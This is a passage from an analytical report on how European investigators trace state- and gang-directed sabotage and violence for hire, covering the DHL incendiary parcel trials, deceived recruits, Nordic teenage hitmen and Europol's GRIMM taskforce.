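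The accounts differ over who asked Kovacs. Kovacs said it was the acquaintance, Nikolai, while Baburov says that he himself asked Kovacs. The Baltic Times gives the acquaintance's name as "Nikolajus Grigorjevicius", and Flis and colleagues call him Nikolai Zagorodny. Russians often address an older man by his first name and patronymic, a middle name formed from his father's first name, so "Nikolai Grigorievich" could easily be Zagorodny.

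Baburov also says that the package came to Riga by bus, whereas the journalists' law-enforcement sources say it arrived in a parcel locker. Kovacs's testimony matches the sources' account. But the package reached Riga twice, the second time by bus, so Baburov may have confused the two deliveries. Flis and colleagues point out that he left one of them out.

In this chain of friends, unlike a Telegram chain, each man knew the next one's real name, and some had known each other for more than thirty years. So journalists could get from a driver in Latvia to a former submarine commander in Russia largely by asking people. The trail stops at Miroshnikov because he is dead, and it is still unknown who, if anyone, asked him to send the package.

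### The GRU and Russia's denial

All the official bodies point to Russian military intelligence (the GRU), but with different degrees of confidence. Eurojust says only that the 22 are suspected of working for it. Lithuanian prosecutors say they have established that the organisers had links to it. In the Lithuanian press, officials say that the GRU itself organised the crimes.

The people involved worked in several countries for weeks and had nothing to gain from burning parcels except their wages. That fits a state much better than a criminal gang. It is weaker evidence of which Russian service was responsible, and in the rail case the Polish authorities changed their minds about that. In the parcel case, the attribution to the GRU has held so far and more countries share it, but nobody has published the detailed evidence for it.

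Russia denies any connection. When Reuters asked about the parcels in April 2025, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, suggested the story might be "another case of fake news or a manifestation of blind Russophobia". He did not address the evidence about Mikhailov or the submariners, most of which became public later.

A guilty verdict in Vilnius might not establish who gave the order either. The charges there are committing a terrorist act and taking part in an organised terrorist group, and the judges could convict without deciding that question, as in the Leyton case.

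### Suspects named, suspects arrested

The list of suspects grew faster than the number of people in custody. Lithuania announced 15 suspects in September 2025, after LRT had sent prosecutors detailed questions. LRT's *Lithuania identifies 16 suspects in terrorism probe of explosives sent through DHL* (2025) reported that by November there were 16, and a court had approved the detention of nine. A suspect whose detention has been approved may still not be in custody, as the case of the alleged "Andrii" shows. The later figure of 22 covers the whole joint investigation, including Poland. The Baltic Times's reference to 16 planned criminal acts looks like a misreading of the 16 suspects.

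Ten of the 22 are on trial, five in Vilnius and five in Warsaw. Another five were wanted on international warrants when the Vilnius trial opened on 17 April 2026 (Blackburn, 2026, *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia starts*). Lithuanian officials describe the five Vilnius defendants as perpetrators and intermediaries, and say the organisers are in Russia and out of reach. Baburov still lives in St Petersburg. Mikhailov escaped after Chebanenko and Bezrukavyi were arrested, and in September 2025 the journalists believed he was hiding in Azerbaijan.

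Even a suspect in custody may not be sent to the country that wants to question him. Police arrested Bezrukavyi in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where he was reportedly training Moldovans to break up street demonstrations. Russia requested his extradition, supposedly to try him for crimes committed in Russia, but Poland had asked earlier, and Bosnia sent him there in February 2025. The following month, Russia put Mikhailov back on its wanted list. Flis and colleagues think it may have done so to be able to seek his extradition if a Western country caught him. If this guess is right, Russia does not regard him as disposable.

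The defendants in Vilnius are Šuranovas, Kovacs, Jencius, Salmanov and a Ukrainian, Vadym Borsuk. All five plead not guilty, although Jencius told the judges he admitted what he had done but had not known he was working for a terrorist group. The charge concerning the group carries a sentence of five years to life. Prosecutors accuse Šuranovas of posting all four parcels. He is no longer in prison. In August 2026 the court ruled that he must keep wearing an electronic tag, according to Diena.lt's *Teismas*.

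In September the court began reviewing video and audio recordings. One video showed a man packing a parcel, and others showed people walking near buildings and getting into cars, according to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026). Footage like this can link two people to the same handover even if they never met.

On 7 October the judges heard a recorded conversation in which one man told another that border guards had appeared in his street, and the second man urged him to delete all their messages, according to Lrytas' *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla* (2026). The newspaper does not identify the speakers. If prosecutors can, the recording would show that the two knew each other and had messages they did not want the authorities to see. It would not show what the messages were about, and people delete chats for many reasons.

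A week later the court started reading out documents and the defendants' earlier interviews, as Lrytas' *Vilniaus apygardos teisme pradėta garsinti DHL padegamųjų siuntų bylos medžiagą* (2026) reported. The court had not announced a verdict by then.

The five in Warsaw are probably the men Flis and colleagues had found in Polish prisons: Bezrukavyi, Chebanenko, Derkavets, Barkov and Sergei Yevseyev, who allegedly helped get cars for the operation. Their trial is separate from the one over the IKEA and Marywilska fires. That trial opened behind closed doors in another Warsaw court on 12 October, without Bardadym, whom Lithuania had not yet handed over.

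In August 2026 Bezrukavyi began to tell the Warsaw court about his role, according to Keshmer's *Si përfundoi një rus i arrestuar në Bosnje*. The journalists say he took orders from Mikhailov, and Derkavets allegedly took his from Warrior. Bezrukavyi and Derkavets can therefore describe the accounts at the top of the known chain, which Kovacs, who was driving a package for a friend, probably cannot. How much they can add depends on whether they ever learned more about those accounts than their handles.

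## Recruits deceived about who they were working for

Vyacheslav Chebanenko, one of the five men on trial in Warsaw over the incendiary parcels, says he knew who was giving him orders but did not know he was moving explosives. A recruit deceived only about the task can still tell police whom he worked for, but one deceived about his employer may sincerely name the wrong one.

### Four states of mind

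In the invented van arson, the handler North22 works for a foreign intelligence service. Marek, the recruit, could be in any of four states of mind about that.

| State of mind | What Marek thinks | What police learn if he tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the principal | North22 works for the service, and Marek has good grounds for thinking so | The name of the service, and the grounds |
| Suspects it | The choice of target makes him think of a foreign state | A guess, and whatever prompted it |
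| Avoids the question | He needs the money and doesn't ask | The instructions, but nothing about who was behind them |
| Believes something false | The owner of the vans wants the insurance money | The wrong principal |

Checking a suspect's story against his phone is a good way for police to catch a liar. It works much less well on someone who believes his handler's lie, because the messages contain the same lie. If North22 wrote at length about the insurance policy, the messages on Marek's phone will match what he says.

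Igor R., a Russian political refugee in Poland, knew he was working for the FSB. LRT's *Russian asylum seeker in Poland admits cooperating with FSB, faces espionage trial* (2025) reports that he had worked in the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's local team in Saransk and that he admitted cooperating with the FSB out of fear. The pressure on him included threats to mobilise his father for the war. Few people outside the Russian state could make that threat credibly, so it was also some evidence that he was dealing with the state.

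The other states of mind are harder to tell apart from outside. The Czech Security Information Service cites a Colombian who set fire to a Prague bus depot for money, and Security Outlines adds that such recruits often do not know they are working for Russian services. That description would fit both a recruit who wondered who he was working for and one who deliberately avoided thinking about it.

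A recruit's state of mind can also change, as Nii Mensah's did after the Leyton fire. By the time a defendant testifies, he has read the indictment and may honestly confuse what he knew during the job with what prosecutors have told him since.

### Chebanenko and Jencius

In July 2026 a Warsaw judge read out contradictory transcripts of Chebanenko's interrogations. In the first, he said his trip to Lithuania in June 2024 had been his own idea. In later ones he admitted that, for money and on Yaroslav Mikhailov's instructions, he had collected the massage pillows in which the devices were hidden, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders*.

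Chebanenko said he had mostly been afraid that someone was setting him up with drugs. Mikhailov assured him there were none and said he would not do that to a friend. When Mikhailov told him to activate all the pillows, Chebanenko refused. Mikhailov was furious, and Chebanenko grew more suspicious. He said he then packed the pillows into a black bag and left it in the boot of a Lexus.

Chebanenko's testimony is valuable evidence of who gave the orders, because he gives a real name and was close enough to the man to call him a friend. His account matches what Flis and colleagues had published about Mikhailov, but it is independent support only if he named Mikhailov before reading about him or hearing the name from an investigator. The testimony does not show who employed Mikhailov.

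His account of the task is less convincing. Prosecutors allege that he set the timers, which would explain why Mikhailov apparently had to send him back to make the devices safe. His refusal to switch on a massage pillow is also odd even by his own account, because drugs inside it would not make switching it on more dangerous. He may have suspected that it contained something worse.

In court, Chebanenko confirmed making the statements but insisted that his friend Alexander Bezrukavyi had known nothing. According to one transcript, however, he had told Bezrukavyi by phone what was going on. The judge said Chebanenko should have read the transcripts more carefully before signing them. Chebanenko replied that he had travelled to interrogations for four hours at a time with a bag over his head, and that under those conditions he had often just agreed with the investigator.

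If that is true, parts of his confession may be the investigator's own theory, which Chebanenko signed, and can't count as confirmation of it. If it is false, the claim could still help a friend who is on trial with him. So far there is only his word for it. He used the claim to retract what he had said about Bezrukavyi, but not what he had said about Mikhailov. He risks little by accusing a man who is out of reach, although Poland has asked Azerbaijan to extradite a "Jaroslav M.", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland charges 4 Ukrainians, 1 Russian in alleged Russia-backed sabotage plot*.

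Daniil Jencius, on trial in Vilnius, described his employer, "Tomas", as a heavily built, bald, bearded man who spoke Russian, according to Lrytas' *Kaltinamasis padegamųjų DHL siuntų byloje* (2026). Jencius had left a job in Klaipėda for Kaliningrad when his mother fell ill with cancer, and he told the court he was the family's only earner.

He admitted he knew the work was illegal but said he thought it was a minor crime. He wondered whether the packages with the SIM cards also held drugs, and he drank constantly on the trips to give himself courage, BNS reported. Officers detained him just after he left Russia, when Tomas was sending him to Germany to receive further instructions there. The creams he had hidden in a Kaunas park mattered because, according to the prosecutor, the incendiary parcels contained cream jars filled with chemicals to strengthen the fire.

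By his own account, Jencius avoided asking who he was working for. He suspected the answer would be bad, and he drank instead. If police had caught him after his first trip and he had told them everything, they might well have looked for drug smugglers in Kaliningrad.

Both men say they suspected drugs. They may be telling the truth, since anyone a stranger pays to move sealed goods across a border might suspect drugs first. But the claim also helps a defendant, because it explains why he behaved like a criminal without implicating him in terrorism.

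### Darya Trepova and "Gestalt"

Darya Trepova gave the pro-war blogger Vladlen Tatarsky a gilded bust of himself in a St Petersburg café on 2 April 2023. A bomb inside it killed him and injured more than 50 other people. A Russian military court sentenced her to 27 years in January 2024. She consistently said she had thought the bust contained a listening device.

Mediazona's *Dasha Tykovka in military court* (2024) gives Trepova's account of how she was recruited. She opposed the war and had asked Roman Popkov, a Russian journalist living in Kyiv, whether she could volunteer in Ukraine. In September 2022 he offered to help her move there and told her about a journalism school. She first did some small jobs, such as buying SIM cards and collecting a book by Tatarsky. Popkov then passed her on to a friend who would arrange the move. She knew this friend only by his Telegram name, "Gestalt".

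She could tell the court that Gestalt had a southern Russian or Ukrainian accent. She could also repeat what he had told her about himself, that he came from Donetsk, went to the gym, worked in cybersecurity and owned a Japanese car. They had spoken by phone but never by video. But she knew Popkov's real name and had seen him on video calls. Russian investigators charged him in his absence with organising the attack.

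They also named a third man, Yuri Denisov, as the technical organiser who sent Trepova the bust. She never mentioned him. Mediazona thinks Denisov and Gestalt were probably different people, partly because Popkov told her in February that he was out walking with Gestalt in Kyiv, at a time when Denisov was supposed to be in Russia. But Popkov might have made that up, and a recruit whose contacts have lied to her can't do much to help investigators work out how many there were.

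When the bust arrived, it was bigger and heavier than she had expected. She asked Gestalt whether this was "like with Darya Dugina", a nationalist commentator killed by a car bomb the previous August. He told her there was only a microphone and a tracker inside. Later he had her place the bust on a windowsill and talk near it, and he wrote "now you are speaking" in the chat while she talked. The test seemed to show that the microphone worked, which made the lie more believable.

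Trepova's handlers deceived her mainly about the task, since she knew she was helping people in Kyiv who opposed the war. *Murder by proxy* (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2024) reports that the FSB blamed the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) for the attack, and that the Washington Post also found that the SBU was behind it. Trepova could not have confirmed the SBU's role, because she thought she was being tested for a job in journalism.

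### Callers posing as the Russian security services

Russians who burned military enlistment offices for telephone scammers are the clearest example of recruits deceived about their employer. Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) counted 187 such attacks between the invasion and the end of 2024, with six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Over the same three years, attacks by opponents of the war fell from 71 to 21 to one.

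The caller claims to be from a bank, the police or the FSB, and says that criminals are about to steal the victim's savings. He has the victim move the money to a "safe" account, which is actually the caller's, and often take out loans as well. Most victims are then left with their debts, but the caller tells some that the thieves are hiding in an enlistment office, that officers are planning a secret operation to catch them, and that a fire would serve as the signal. He sends forged documents and forbids the victim to discuss any of it.

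It can be very hard to convince recruits that they have been deceived. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss that she was working with the FSB and had signed a non-disclosure agreement. He told her they were fraudsters, but she did not believe him. Ekaterina Babaeva livestreamed to the callers while her 17-year-old son threw a Molotov cocktail. Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old pensioner in St Petersburg, went home after the fire expecting the authorities to thank her. When two officers came to her door at 2 a.m., she did not realise it was about the fire.

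If Kurbanova had told those officers everything she believed about the arson, she would have said that the Russian security services ordered it. Russian police could dismiss this at once, because they work for the same state as the supposed employer. German police would find it harder to dismiss a recruit's sincere claim that Ukrainian intelligence had hired him. They could ask Kyiv, but Kyiv would presumably deny it whether or not it was true.

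A recruit's behaviour can also give a false impression of who they were working for. Yelena Belova, aged 65, set fire to a senior officer's BMW in Moscow in August 2022 and shouted "Glory to our beautiful Ukraine!" during her arrest. Anti-war Telegram channels celebrated her as one of their own before it became clear that phone scammers had pushed her into it, according to Meduza (2023).

Sometimes the callers admit the deception. Tuaita Shamsudinova, who started a small fire at an enlistment office in Tver, soon realised what had happened and reproached the man on the phone. He replied that the police were already looking for her and that he was a scammer.

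Investigators can establish that a recruit's supposed employer was fake without learning who the real one was. Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions* (2024) reports that after 34 attacks in ten days in December 2024, the FSB said the scammers "operate from Ukraine". Fraudulent call centres existed in Ukraine before the war, but Mediazona found it unclear who had brought them into the war or on what terms. The Ukrainian authorities distance themselves from the calls.

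### Recruits killed by the devices they carried

On 11 March 2025, a bomb exploded near the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk, in western Ukraine, while two boys were carrying it. The 17-year-old died, the 15-year-old was badly hurt, and two passers-by had less serious injuries. The next day, the SBU and the police said that Russian services had recruited the boys and set off the bomb remotely while the boys were taking it to a drop-off point (Protz, 2025, *Explosions in Ivano-Frankivsk*).

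The boys had answered a Telegram advert promising $1,700. Ukrainian police said that the Russian services "tried to eliminate all the perpetrators", according to TVP World's *Russia blows up two Ukrainian teens recruited for terror attack*. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes an explosion in Mykolaiv nearly a month earlier, in which the bomb could also be tracked by GPS and detonated remotely. The SBU's deputy head, Serhii Andrushchenko, called this a new tactic that lets Russia carry out an attack and get rid of the attackers, The Kyiv Independent reports in *Russian intelligence recruited teenagers for terrorist attack in western Ukraine, SBU claims*.

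All of this information comes from one side in a war. Examining the remains of a device can show that someone could have set it off from a distance, but it is harder to show why he did so at that moment. He may have wanted to silence the boys, or he may have wanted an explosion near the station and not cared who was holding the bomb. Either way, the boys did not know that he would have been willing to kill them.

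A dead recruit can't describe voices, correct a mistranslated message or recognise a photograph. Some evidence does survive, such as the living witness in Ivano-Frankivsk and the flat near the station that the boys had used. There would have been more in Rivne, where officers detained two 19-year-olds in early 2025 as they were placing a bomb at a police station. United24 Media's *Russian Intelligence Recruits Two Teens For Suicide Mission in Ukraine* reports that, according to the SBU, the handlers had meant to set off the bomb by phone while the two were planting it. A recruit who learns that his handler was about to kill him has an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

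Trepova thinks the same almost happened to her. The Moscow Times' *I Was Sent to My Death* (2024) quotes her telling the court, "In reality, I was sent with a bomb to my death." Her claim has some support. The day before the bombing, Gestalt had made her install an app that gave him access to her phone's location and microphone, and she had the phone with her in the café. If he was using the app, he could have known that she was still there when the bomb went off.

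### How courts have tested claims of ignorance

Recruits would deny knowing who they were working for whether or not they knew, so a denial alone is very weak evidence that they were deceived. It is also the obvious defence when the charge depends on what the accused knew. Courts have therefore looked for other evidence, mostly in messages, pay and behaviour.

Trepova wrote to her husband about preparing for "D-Day", and to her friend Milana Khavanova that she was afraid she would die or go to prison. A psychologist working for the investigators concluded from such messages that she had known about the explosives. Khavanova said this was just how the two of them talked. The message about dying suggests that Trepova did not fully believe the story about the microphone, but it doesn't show that she knew there was a bomb.

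The messages that could settle it are missing. She and Popkov had set theirs to delete automatically, and after the explosion she found that her chat with Gestalt was empty. In her final statement she argued that the court was treating the missing messages as proof that she had something to hide. Meduza's *‘You made her into a walking bomb’* (2024) reports a letter in which her husband begged Popkov to publish screenshots. Popkov had at first denied giving her any orders. He then wrote that her testimony was true, but he would not discuss the operation. His backing is only weak evidence for her account, because he has said he wants her freed and has contradicted himself.

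Pay can show that a recruit had reason to be suspicious. Trepova was surprised to get 17,000 roubles for fetching a book, and investigators counted 191,470 roubles in bitcoin over about four months. Jencius's fee was also high for burying a few SIM cards, whereas the two men acquitted by the Stuttgart court had received nothing. In the phone scams, it was mostly the recruits who paid the callers. Olga Morozova, a 77-year-old from Kaluga, had handed over 800,000 roubles before she tried to burn an enlistment office, and very few willing accomplices pay to take part. But the callers had also promised Kurbanova 50,000 roubles as a "reward from the state", and investigators treated her as someone who had worked with the callers for money.

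How much a recruit's behaviour reveals depends largely on whether it came before or after the attack. Trepova cut off her hair, shaved her eyebrows and hid in a cupboard after the explosion, when an innocent courier would have been just as frightened. Her earlier behaviour is more informative. She kept the bust in her flat for most of a month, and she and Khavanova both shook it. She told another friend not to touch it because it was a present. In the café she sat a few metres from it. The prosecutor pointed out how nervous she looked, but anyone secretly planting a microphone on a man surrounded by his supporters would look nervous too.

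On this evidence, Trepova probably did not know about the bomb, though she had suspected there was one and let Gestalt persuade her otherwise. The verdict is weak evidence of what she knew because, according to The Bell's *Record sentence for woman who killed pro-Russian blogger*, the court did not consider whether she had meant to kill Tatarsky.

Recruits can understand the task and be wrong only about the employer, as the arson verdicts show. Mediazona read 45 of them. In 26, the judges accepted that someone had deceived the defendant, and in 23 they found that the defendant had acted together with the callers. Eleven verdicts include both findings, which are compatible because someone can believe that the FSB has asked for a fire and still light it on purpose. Roman Lavrynovych likewise went to prison in England without knowing whose property he had burned.

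The defendants fully confessed in 39 of the 45 cases, and 17 agreed to a procedure in which the court does not examine the evidence. The confessions establish who lit the fires but are poor evidence of collusion, since defendants tended to accept the investigators' version even where it contradicted their own testimony. Sentences varied widely. Morozova received a one-year suspended sentence, while Kurbanova, whom investigators had charged with terrorism for much the same act, got ten years.

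The Vilnius judges have not yet decided what Jencius knew. He wiped the goods clean and buried SIM cards, which fits his admission that he knew he was breaking the law but doesn't show that he knew about the fires. He told the court many of these details himself, which counts slightly in his favour, because someone inventing an innocent story would have had good reason to leave them out.

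## Teenagers hired for violence in Sweden and Denmark

Gangs in Sweden and Denmark also hire strangers, many of them children, through messaging apps to commit violence. Drug gangs order most of this violence, so these cases offer a comparison with the Russian ones.

### Europol's four roles

Security Management's *Violence-as-a-Service Providers Increasingly Recruit Minors to Carry Out Harmful Acts* describes the four roles Europol identifies in the business it calls violence-as-a-service. An instigator orders the crime and pays for it, usually from another country. A recruiter looks for someone to commit it, mostly on encrypted messaging apps and gaming or chat platforms. An enabler arranges the tools, contacts and money, and a perpetrator carries out the attack. In the invented van arson, the foreign intelligence service would be the instigator, North22 the recruiter, the man in the car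 park the enabler and Marek the perpetrator.

Europol says this division makes it harder to trace whoever is in charge. It has also found that perpetrators increasingly know little about their victims. In March 2025, a teenage recruit in Stockholm shot dead a 16-year-old who had just left a gym with his friends. Detectives told the boy's mother he had been in the wrong place at the wrong time, according to ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026). Murder detectives usually look for someone who wanted the victim dead, but this doesn't help them find who ordered the killing if the gunman shot the wrong person.

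Gangs choose minors partly because a child with no criminal record attracts less police attention. Swedish prosecutors cannot charge anyone under 15, and older teenagers face lighter penalties than adults. Gangs have offered children as young as 13 up to €20,000 for a shooting, bombing or arson attack, according to OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025). Gangs also seem to have plenty of candidates, since Europol's analysts describe young people looking for such assignments.

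The age limit affects questioning too. A 13-year-old faces no sentence that could be reduced, so police cannot offer him the kind of bargain that Daniil Bardadym's lawyer sought in Vilnius. He also risks nothing in court by talking, though he may be more afraid of the gang than of a judge.

### The 13-year-old in Gothenburg

On 10 October 2024, a 13-year-old boy opened fire on the entrance to an office of Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, in Gothenburg. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested him, but he was too young to stand trial. In April 2025, the Gothenburg District Court sentenced four teenagers for recruiting him, supplying the gun and organising the shooting, according to The Times of Israel's *Sweden sentences four teens over shooting attack on Israeli defense company* (2025). Two 19-year-olds got five years each, and another defendant got slightly less.

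The fourth, who was 15 at the time of the shooting, got 20 months of juvenile detention. Free Malaysia Today's *3 teens convicted over shooting attack on Israeli defence firm* (2025) reports that the court found he had persuaded the 13-year-old to shoot, knowing there was a considerable risk that someone could die. So investigators identified the gunman's recruiter, but prosecutors told the court they still did not know who the mastermind was. The Times of Israel does not report whether the 13-year-old knew his recruiter's real name or had heard of anyone above him.

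The court convicted the 15-year-old of *instigating* attempted murder, although in Europol's terms he was a recruiter. An instigator in a Swedish verdict may therefore be someone who persuaded another person to commit a crime that a third person had ordered.

Other Swedish investigations have gone further up the chain of command. In August 2024 a court south of Stockholm convicted a boy of shooting three people dead in two homes on consecutive nights. It also convicted a second boy who had ordered the shootings, a girl who had fetched the automatic weapon, and a man who had paid for the gunman's taxis. Södertörns tingsrätt's *Sammanfattning dom i mål B 15631-23* (2024), the court's summary, connects the killings to a conflict inside a criminal network. It does not state how police found the boy who gave the order, or whether someone older had asked him to give it.

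In September 2023, three bombs went off within four days in Sweden, two at blocks of flats and one between two houses, where it killed a young woman. According to Sveriges Domstolar's summary of the judgment, *Mål om sprängdåd i Hässelby, Linköping och Fullerö*, the court found that two people had ordered all three bombings over Signal. Eight defendants stood trial, including the man who had supplied the bombs and the man who had placed and detonated them, but the summary does not describe any of the eight as one of the people who ordered the bombings. Police may know who those two people are, or may know only their Signal accounts.

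Two of the eight, aged 16 and 17, had ridden to one bombing in the same car as the bombers. The court acquitted them because prosecutors had not proved that they realised there might be a bomb in the car. If they did not realise it, they could have told police very little beyond who was in the car.

### What the boy in Værløse knew

On 16 November 2026, a court in Lyngby, near Copenhagen, sentenced a Swedish boy to five and a half years for attempted murder. He was 15 years and two months old when he accepted an offer in the summer of 2025 to go to Denmark and kill someone. His school in Linköping had expelled him for hitting another boy and taking his jacket, according to B.T.'s *Hidtil yngste svenske dreng idømmes fem et halvt år for drabsforsøg* (2026). He spent three days in a flat in Værløse, where he received a pistol, 13 cartridges, a latex mask and disposable gloves.

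The boy denied the charge and told the court that "they" had not said much about the plan because he had not agreed to the murder. Jyllands-Posten's *Svensk dreng kendes skyldig i sag om bestilling af drab* (2026) quotes this statement, but neither newspaper gives a name, handle or description for the person who made him the offer. The judges and jurors evidently did not believe that he had refused, but he may still have been telling the truth about how little he knew, because police have never found out who was supposed to be killed, or where.

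Investigators found a 29-year-old man living in Denmark who had provided the flat and bought the boy's food at a supermarket. He was sentenced to seven years in prison for his part in the attempted murder. The court cleared another man and a woman of helping to prepare a killing, but convicted that man of possessing the pistol. The known trail leads to what Europol calls an enabler, whose job required him to be there in person.

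Johannes Natland, an 18-year-old from Norway, is a clearer example of a recruit who knew his contact only by a handle. Messages on his phone showed that someone had hired him to kill for €25,000. They also showed that a contact calling himself "Agent47" had told him the job was in Great Britain and was "As easy as can be." Natland collected two handguns from a hiding place in woodland near Huddersfield, and police arrested him in his hotel room on 19 March 2025. Nobody has identified his target either. Yet a Norwegian court has sentenced a 17-year-old to 14 years for his role in recruiting Natland, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Teen 'hitman' guilty of UK murder plot*, which does not say whether the 17-year-old was Agent47 or how the Norwegian police caught him.

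The missing targets matter because a target often helps identify the client. In Leyton, the warehouse's shipments to Ukraine helped to show who wanted it burned. When police stop a gunman before anyone has told him whom to shoot, they may save a life, but they also lose that clue.

### What GRIMM's figures show

In April 2025 Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM to combat this kind of crime. Sweden leads it, and police from 11 countries now take part. Europol's *Operational Taskforce GRIMM* reports 193 arrests in the first six months. The breakdown by role comes from Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'*, which quotes the technology news site The Register.

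| Role | Arrests in the first six months | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers | 40 | 21% |
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

In its first year, Europol's GRIMM taskforce made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people linked to violence for hire, according to *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026). By June 2026, it had made nearly 300 arrests, identified more than 1,500 people and found more than 15,000 online accounts, ABC News reported. That is about ten accounts for each identified person, although some may belong to people police have not identified.

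Police arrested more recruiters than perpetrators, so they can clearly catch people who recruit through messaging apps, and not only the teenagers, at least in these gangs. There is much less evidence that police can reach the people who order and pay for the attacks. Only about one arrest in 32 was of an instigator, though Europol regarded five of the six instigators as "high-value targets". A chain has fewer instigators than perpetrators, and one instigator may order many attacks, so the low share of arrests does not by itself mean that most instigators escape.

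The recruiter figure also needs care, because "recruiter" describes what someone did, not how senior he was. The 15-year-old in Gothenburg and Natland's 17-year-old would both count as recruiters. Some of the 84 may have been teenagers who passed a job on to a friend and knew little more about the client than the friend did.

The figures do not show how many recruiters police found through an arrested teenager. The table would be the same if the phones of the 63 perpetrators had led police to all 84 recruiters, or if the phones had led to none and police had found all 84 by watching the group chats where recruiters advertise. It therefore gives no estimate of p, the chance that one arrest exposes the handler. Many arrests may have failed to expose a handler even though many recruiters are in custody.

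The totals also don't show how many of the suspects courts convicted, or how many perpetrators had a recruiter who is still unknown. National police might have caught some of these people without a taskforce. The rise in arrests could also mean only that there was more of this crime to investigate.

### How police reached recruiters

Recruiters have to advertise, and each advert exposes their activity to more people. A Swedish appeal court found that one person, identified as SN, had posted messages in several Signal groups in November 2024. The groups had more than a hundred members and dealt mainly in drugs. The messages were short and vague, but the court held that they could only be offers of work as a killer, according to a document from Åklagarmyndigheten, the Swedish prosecution authority. Signal's encryption did not keep SN out of court, and it offers little protection if a group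 member shows the messages to the police.

Police have also met Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat to discuss how to curb recruitment, and Europol reports that online service providers work alongside the taskforce. Theodor Smedius, a Swedish police superintendent, told Blackburn that this was a positive development but that some platforms "still won't come to the table". A platform can hand over only what its records and rules allow, and a recruiter can move the conversation to a platform that keeps fewer records.

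The taskforce is also supposed to share intelligence and run joint investigations, according to *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025). This is useful because the perpetrator, the recruiter and the victim are often in different countries. After an attempted murder in Tamm, Germany, in May 2025, police arrested two suspects in the Netherlands that October, according to Fudzilla. In January 2026 Swedish police arrested a minor over a shooting outside a prison in the Dutch city of Alphen aan den Rijn. Eight months later the Moroccan authorities arrested a 21-year-old Swede whom *Weer aanhouding van verdachte recruiter voor crime-as-a-service-diensten* (Chaudron, 2026) links to the same shooting. Nobody has said publicly whether the minor's arrest helped investigators find the 21-year-old.

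He was one of five suspected organisers and recruiters arrested in August and September 2026, three of them in Morocco, one in Spain and one in France. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) describes four of the five as high-value targets. The EU Most Wanted website had published profiles of three of the suspects between April and June. A wanted notice can help only after investigators have a name or a photograph, so in these cases they already had more than an online handle.

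Police suspect the man arrested in Spain, also a 21-year-old Swede, of involvement in around 20 serious crimes. He allegedly trained young recruits to use guns and explosives that he supplied. If so, his recruits could probably describe him.

The biggest difference from the Russian cases is where the suspects live. Spain and France help other EU countries arrest wanted people, and Morocco was willing to arrest three. The October announcement reports no extraditions from Morocco, so it is unclear whether or when those three will face a court in Scandinavia. They are still more likely to be tried there than Mikhail Mirgorodsky, the alleged "Andrii", is to be tried for the cases against him, because he is in Russia. This better chance of a trial gives police more reason to spend months identifying a gang recruiter.

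### When a gang may be working for Iran

In May 2024 Säpo, the Swedish security service, said that Iran was recruiting members of Swedish gangs to attack Israeli and other interests in Sweden. Iran denied it. If Säpo is right, some of these recruitment chains start with a state, and the gang in between makes the state's role harder to see.

On 2 October 2024 two Swedes aged 16 and 18 threw two hand grenades towards the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen. The grenades exploded on the terrace of a nearby house, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested the pair at the city's main railway station as they prepared to leave for Amsterdam, according to The New Arab's *Denmark tries two for grenade attack at Israeli embassy* (2025). In February 2026 a Copenhagen court sentenced them to 12 and 14 years for terrorism and attempted murder. The court found they had planned the attack with one or more unidentified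 accomplices from a criminal network in Sweden, according to Euronews' *Two Swedish citizens jailed in Denmark for grenade attack near Israeli embassy* (2026). Lawyers for both men said they would appeal.

The younger man seems to have known more about his employers than Natland or the boy in Værløse did. He admitted belonging to Foxtrot, a Swedish network that smuggles drugs and carries out violent crimes, and said it had recruited him while he was at secondary school. Both men said they had thrown the grenades for money and denied any ideological motive. An operative can know which gang he works for without knowing who is paying the gang.

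The prosecutor, Søren Harbo, said that the network had acted as "the armed wing of a Middle Eastern terrorist organisation", but did not name the organisation in that statement. According to a police statement in The Local's *Two Swedes jailed in Denmark for attack on Israeli embassy* (2026), the attack was terrorism because the two had meant to seriously frighten the Israeli and Danish populations. The terrorism verdict therefore did not depend on the organisation's name.

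The target is some evidence of an outside client, since a drug gang has no obvious business reason to attack an embassy. Someone had also fired shots at Israel's embassy in Stockholm hours earlier, and Swedish prosecutors have charged the younger man over that attack too. Two attacks so close together suggest a common plan, but someone other than Iran could have made it. The evidence is even weaker in the Elbit case, because the verdict mentioned no motive.

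Britain and the United States have imposed sanctions on Foxtrot, and the Crown Prosecution Service says the network has links to the Iranian regime. British prosecutors argued that Natland was acting for Foxtrot when he travelled to Huddersfield. Nobody knows whom he was supposed to kill, so the order might have come from Iran, but it could just as well have been about a drug debt. A gang that sometimes works for a state also has its own enemies, so each job requires separate evidence of who ordered it.

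## What messaging accounts and payment wallets can show

Recruits never see the records that messaging companies, phone networks and cryptocurrency exchanges keep about handlers. In the parcel case, Lithuanian prosecutors say that recruiters used Telegram and offered cryptocurrency (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Russia-linked group planned parcel bomb attacks in Europe*). Investigators there could look for both an account and a wallet, but they usually need an arrested recruit's phone to know which ones to ask about.

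### Four kinds of account record

Suppose police have the phone of Marek, the invented recruit, and want to know more about North22.

| Record | What it would contain | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Message content | What North22 wrote to Marek | Marek, North22 and, for ordinary chats, Telegram |
| Registration details | North22's phone number and display name | Telegram, while the phone company may know who has the number |
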